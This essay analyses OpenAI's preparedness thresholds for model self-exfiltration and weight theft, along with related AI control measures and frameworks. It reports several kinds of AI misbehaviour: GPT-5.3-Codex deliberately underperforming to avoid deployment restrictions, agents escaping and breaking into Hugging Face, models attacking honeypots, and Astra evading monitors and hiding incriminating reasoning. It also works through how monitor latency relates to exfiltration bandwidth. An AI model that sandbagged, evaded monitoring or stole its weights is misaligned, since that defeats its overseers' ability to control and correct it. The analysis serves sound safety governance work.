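The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for self-exfiltration, which does not fit neatly into any of the categories that replaced model autonomy. Autonomous replication and adaptation seems closest, since it covers surviving, replicating and resisting shutdown. But OpenAI limits that category to severe harm that a model causes without using abilities from a Tracked Category. This excludes an agent that hacks its way to its weights, because hacking is a tracked ability.

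That leaves the cyber category, which covers the theft only indirectly. OpenAI warns that a model able to bypass its sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. It welcomes the attention to internal deployment but raises moderate concern about the thresholds, especially the one for cyber. That concern is reasonable, because if a model's cyber level is too low to trigger these safeguards, no other Tracked Category requires OpenAI to protect itself against the model.

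### GPT-5.3-Codex and the rule of precaution

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. To choose its tests, OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm. It found that each had required three skills. It used its CTF challenges to test for discovering advanced exploits, its Cyber Range for automating an attack from start to finish, and CVE-Bench for operating consistently.

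A High model would need all three skills, so failing one test was a reason to place a model below High, as had happened with GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests. Passing was "necessary but not sufficient" for High, but OpenAI treated the model as High because it could no longer rule out that the model had that level of ability.

The precaution makes sense because OpenAI may release a powerful hacking tool with too little protection if it wrongly treats a model as below High. Wrongly treating a model as High is a much less serious mistake, since it results in unnecessary restrictions for some customers.

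In the same system card, OpenAI wrote that high cyber ability can remove a key bottleneck to risks inside the company. It said a model with a propensity to self-exfiltrate "could plausibly succeed" if it also had further abilities such as long-range autonomy. OpenAI did not yet have evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had either the propensity or the autonomy.

### The dispute over "in conjunction with"

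Under the 2025 framework, a High cyber rating requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had recently noticed that this wording was ambiguous. It said it meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to clarify this in future versions.

Critics said that OpenAI had broken its own policy. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) recounts the February dispute and quotes Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, who warned at the time that OpenAI might have skipped required safeguards.

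The table shows when each reading requires misalignment safeguards on account of a model's cyber level:

| | Long-range autonomy established | Long-range autonomy not established |
|---|---|---|
| High in cybersecurity | Critics: required. OpenAI: required. | Critics: required. OpenAI: not required. |
| Below High in cybersecurity | Critics: not required. OpenAI: not required. | Critics: not required. OpenAI: not required. |

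The readings differ in only one of the four cells, and GPT-5.3-Codex was in it.

The framework's text partly supports each side. OpenAI put the phrase "in conjunction with" in the column that describes the risk, but the column that lists the required safeguards contains no such condition, which favours the critics. But OpenAI's entry for long-range autonomy suggests requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment for models that are High in any Tracked Category. If a High cyber rating already triggered those safeguards by itself, that entry would add little for cyber.

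An appendix to the framework lists five claims that OpenAI could use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. One is that the model lacks autonomous capability, which the appendix suggests supporting with evaluations showing that the model cannot act autonomously in the way the threat requires. So even on the critics' reading, OpenAI could have met the requirement by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to pose the threat, whereas on OpenAI's reading, it did not have to show anything until evidence of autonomy appeared.

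The dispute is therefore largely about the burden of proof, and the critics have the better argument on that point. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy, so it could not have shown that the model lacked this ability. It also assumed that the model had High cyber ability because it could not rule that out, yet it relied on the absence of evidence for long-range autonomy, which it could not confidently rule out either.

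OpenAI had some protection in place from five months of monitoring its internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and the results suggested that the model had a low propensity for misalignment. But the monitoring was asynchronous, meaning that it reviewed actions after they had happened, and OpenAI said it would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. The delay is a serious limitation in guarding against weight theft, because a company cannot get the weights back once they are stolen.

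### What would establish the autonomy half

OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient to realise a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. The definition includes tricking people when the attack requires it. A good test would therefore give the model a general goal, a long time limit, a defended target and no help.

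In February, OpenAI instead relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests whether an agent can complete set tasks from a command line. A model may do well on these tasks and still lose track of a plan over several days, or do badly only because it lacks one of the technical skills the tasks require.

The system card contained better evidence elsewhere. In its discussion of the Cyber Range results, OpenAI wrote that the model's steady progress through long operations suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI, the US government's testing body, found that the model was still producing new results on difficult cyber tasks after 50 million tokens and tens of hours of analysis. These findings are a reason to doubt that the model lacked long-range autonomy in OpenAI's sense, though they don't prove that it had it, because people had set the tasks and no defenders were trying to stop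 the model.

OpenAI's definitions also overlap. One way to be High in cybersecurity is to automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model that can do that nearly meets the definition of long-range autonomy, because it can carry out a cyberattack without direction. The main gaps are that a person might still choose the target and the attack might not require deceiving anyone. A model can more easily be High without being autonomous if it qualifies the other way, by finding and exploiting flaws that people then use. But OpenAI said it could not rule out either capability for GPT-5.3-Codex. If the company could not rule out fully automated attacks, it is hard to see how it could be confident that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

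A low autonomy score would also need careful interpretation, because a model may underperform on purpose. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its abilities, in some cases reasoning about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI recommends either finding a way to overcome such behaviour or assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. A company that applied the same rule to autonomy could not treat a low score alone as a pass.

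Long-range autonomy may also be the wrong ability to require. A research agent with legitimate access to a file of weights might need only a few hours and a short series of actions to send it out of the company, so it could be dangerous even if it can't work alone for days.

### What the July incident added

In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the agents worked for days without human direction, which provided evidence about autonomy that OpenAI's tests had not. Johnson told Nolan that the model involved "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were.

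He is right about the July models, at least for most of OpenAI's definition. Two parts remain open, because the attack did not involve deceiving people, as far as the published accounts show, and the damage was far below severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. A large group of agents that shared discoveries carried out the attack, but a company that runs many copies of a model has to protect itself against what the copies can do together.

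The incident does not settle the February dispute, because OpenAI has not named GPT-5.3-Codex among the models responsible, and a later model's autonomy is weak evidence about an earlier one's. But the attack demonstrated most of the ability in question soon after OpenAI said it had no evidence of that ability. If a rule applies only once such evidence exists, the evidence may come from a real incident.

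Both readings of the framework would require safeguards for a model that is High in cybersecurity and has long-range autonomy. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, as High. It is less clear whether the framework covered the research model responsible for most of the activity. The framework covers models that OpenAI plans to release, and internal agents that substantially advance the frontier of capability. OpenAI never intended to release this model, so coverage depends on how much it advanced the frontier. The framework also does not define "large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI could argue that a test run is not a deployment.

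The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the incident. It had not applied those safeguards to the internal work in which the model escaped.

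Some experts went further and said the model had reached the Critical level. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Nolan that it looked "awfully like" a Critical model and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. OpenAI did not answer directly. Johnson thought a plain reading supported the designation but saw some room for doubt, because the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", which might mean that a model has to show it can take deep control of an operating system.

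### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

Within weeks, OpenAI had to apply the Critical threshold to another model, Astra. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before after a few days of evaluations. On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first model it had placed at that level.

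Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating-system kernel were the main evidence for the designation. The kernel attack gave it the kind of deep control Johnson had thought might be necessary. Still, one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to use judgement, and it was cautious, as it had been in February.

It is less clear that OpenAI did what the framework requires at this level. The framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI halted only part of its work. It paused work on Astra that did not meet its new controls, stopped some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until August 28, but it continued smaller-scale work under stricter rules. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, and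 it described many of them in public. In 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it designated Astra Critical without having published an update. Outsiders therefore had no published Critical standard to compare the safeguards with.

The dispute about "in conjunction with" matters less for a Critical model, because OpenAI has to protect against the model during development however autonomous it is. OpenAI says that a model like Astra could cause severe harm if malicious people used it or if it took unauthorised actions itself, and that the second danger applies to internal development as well as to release. Although the rule for Critical models doesn't depend on autonomy, OpenAI's system card for Astra attributes the need for internal safeguards to both the model's cyber capabilities and its "ability to act autonomously". OpenAI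 seems to have accepted that Astra meets the autonomy condition, but it does not cite a test in that passage.

The safeguards include much stronger monitoring than in February. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful systems. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

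Whether monitoring that responds within an hour can stop a theft depends on how quickly data can leave the company. At 1 gigabit per second, an agent could move 450 gigabytes in an hour, less than half of a one-terabyte file, but at 10 gigabits per second it could move 4.5 terabytes. The monitoring and the limit on outgoing data therefore depend on each other, although a threshold rule would normally count them as separate safeguards.

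OpenAI also tested Astra's willingness to attack the systems around it. It added "honeypots", tempting targets that a model could attack instead of solving its task, to the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted them in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

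Other results in the card suggest the opposite. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded on certain sabotage tasks. Neither the cyber threshold nor the definition of long-range autonomy covers the ability to evade monitors, which an agent would need to steal weights.

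### The unfinished rewrite

In August 2026, OpenAI announced it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* describes the change as a response to models approaching or reaching the critical thresholds the company had imagined in the document. OpenAI appears not to have published a new version by early October, so the April 2025 text still applied.

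OpenAI has said that the revision will bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and better reflect the environments in which models operate. Considering the environment could partly restore the 2023 threshold, which depended on the company's actual security. But in the announcement, OpenAI does not mention a threshold for weight theft or the clarification about long-range autonomy that it promised in February.

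OpenAI's published commitments on weights currently concern protective measures, including encryption and tighter access controls for Astra's checkpoints, rather than thresholds. These measures would make theft harder regardless of the model's autonomy, but they do not establish how capable the model would have to be to overcome them.

The Next Web reports that in July OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team, which had been responsible for the framework, and described the move as streamlining. Outside organisations are to take part in the revision.

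### Separate tiers for cyber-offense and loss of control

OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has its own levels and explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) announced it in May and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

The newer document covers cyber-offense and loss of control as separate risks, each with three tiers:

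| Tier | Cyber-offense | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives help comparable to public resources, or technical help with known methods of attack | Completes complex tasks reliably but below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations |
| 2 | Close to the High threshold | Roughly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks; can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought |
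| 3 | Almost the same as the Critical threshold | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects; works alone for long periods; monitoring cannot reliably detect or exclude evasion |

OpenAI defines loss of control as being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition includes a model that evades its developer's controls or does something that would count as theft if a human did it. Self-exfiltration fits this definition well, although the tiers do not mention it.

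For weight theft, these tiers have a clear advantage over the condition OpenAI applied in February because they include stealth. An agent that can work alone for a week but sets off every alarm is less likely to succeed than one that works unnoticed for three hours. Evading detection is also the skill at which leading models have done worst in tests.

Astra also seems to rank higher on the tiers for cyber-offense than for loss of control. Its Critical designation corresponds to Tier 3 for cyber-offense. Its results against OpenAI's monitors look weaker than Tier 2 for loss of control, which requires reliable evasion, because Astra evaded the monitors only sometimes and when instructed to. A model would need both abilities to steal its own weights, so the lower result may better indicate whether it would succeed. However, the tier descriptions contain no rule for combining the two results,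 and OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

The two frameworks also define serious harm differently. The governance framework covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in the Preparedness Framework. A theft could therefore count as a serious risk under one but not the other.

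### Google DeepMind and the European Union

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, treats hacking mainly as a misuse risk. The ability to automate AI research triggers a safety review before large-scale internal deployment. A model with exceptional hacking skill but limited research ability could therefore avoid that review, although its hacking skill would trigger one under OpenAI's rules.

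Google DeepMind addresses misalignment through exploratory levels for what it calls instrumental reasoning. A model reaches the first level when it understands its situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, that without further safeguards the company cannot rule out the model undermining human control. OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers also include stealth, and OpenAI takes a similarly cautious approach when it is uncertain whether a model has High cyber ability.

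The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, directly addresses exfiltration by models. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists cyber-offense and loss of control as separate major risks, and OpenAI's governance framework also separates them. The provision on exfiltration is in the code's security section, which treats a model that exfiltrates itself as a kind of insider threat and calls for sandboxing models to reduce the risk.

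Because the provision is there, a developer does not have to wait for a particular cyber or autonomy score before acting. But a sandbox is only the outermost barrier, and agents escaped from several sandboxes in 2026. The provision's idea of the model as an insider is more useful, because it directs attention to what an agent has permission to access.

### Three ways to combine the results

These rules use, in different mixtures, three methods of combining evidence about hacking with evidence about autonomy.

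#### Separate categories

A company can set a separate threshold for each ability and act when a model crosses any of them, as OpenAI planned in 2023. Specialists can then design the tests for each ability, and a delay in measuring one does not delay the response to another.

If each skill has a separate threshold, a model could stay below all of them and still be able to steal its weights, because a theft might take only moderate hacking skill combined with good access and moderate stealth. In 2023, OpenAI avoided this problem by giving self-exfiltration its own threshold. A company that drops that threshold and keeps only the ones for separate skills loses this protection.

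#### A joint condition

OpenAI reads its 2025 rule as requiring both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy. This is a sensible description of the danger, since a model that finds flaws but cannot act alone is mainly a risk when other people use it. But requiring both makes OpenAI more likely to miss a real danger when deciding whether to act.

Suppose that a model has both abilities, and that each test independently detects its ability 80% of the time. A rule that requires two positive results takes effect only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), while a rule that requires at least one takes effect 96% of the time (1 − 0.2 × 0.2). But requiring both reduces false alarms. If a model has neither ability and each test independently gives a false positive 10% of the time, the rule that requires both takes effect 1% of the time, compared with 19% for the rule that requires at least one.

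Which rule is better depends on how much harm each mistake does. A company can switch off unnecessary monitoring, which uses about a fifth of the computing power it covers, but it cannot undo a theft. The joint rule is also only as reliable as its weaker test, and in February OpenAI had no robust test of autonomy.

A joint condition would be more defensible if it treated uncertainty the same way for both abilities. The company would then need safeguards unless it could rule out at least one ability. This version would probably have required the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI could not rule out either ability.

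#### One scenario judged as a whole

The third method is to ask whether a particular agent, given its actual access, could get the weights past the company's actual defences. The 2023 threshold was a short version of this question, and Anthropic's argument about self-exfiltration is a longer one. Only this method accounts for access. Two agents running the same model have the same cyber and autonomy scores, but one may work on a customer's laptop and the other on a system that stores checkpoints.

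A judgement about a whole scenario is also the hardest to check. Like Anthropic's risk reports, it relies on confidential facts and soon goes out of date, and a company under commercial pressure may find reasons to reach the answer that suits it. A fixed score is a cruder test, but it is harder to dispute afterwards.

OpenAI's 2025 framework describes a "canary evaluation", which would make such judgements easier to test. In this evaluation, a model attacks deliberately weakened versions of the company's own controls. If the attack fails, the company has good reason to trust the real controls. They may still hold even if the attack succeeds, but the company then has to find other evidence that they do. Sandbox Bench is close to being such a test for sandboxes and proxies. A similar test for stored weights would include a weakened access rule, a loose limit on outgoing data and a slow monitor.

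The methods work best in sequence. Cyber scores are easy to obtain and already exist for every leading model, so a High score is a reasonable trigger. The company should then have to assess the whole scenario, including what its agents can reach and how well they can hide. That assessment should include evidence about autonomy. The company could argue that its model cannot act alone, but it would have to support the claim with tests. The appendix to OpenAI's 2025 framework already allows this kind of argument.
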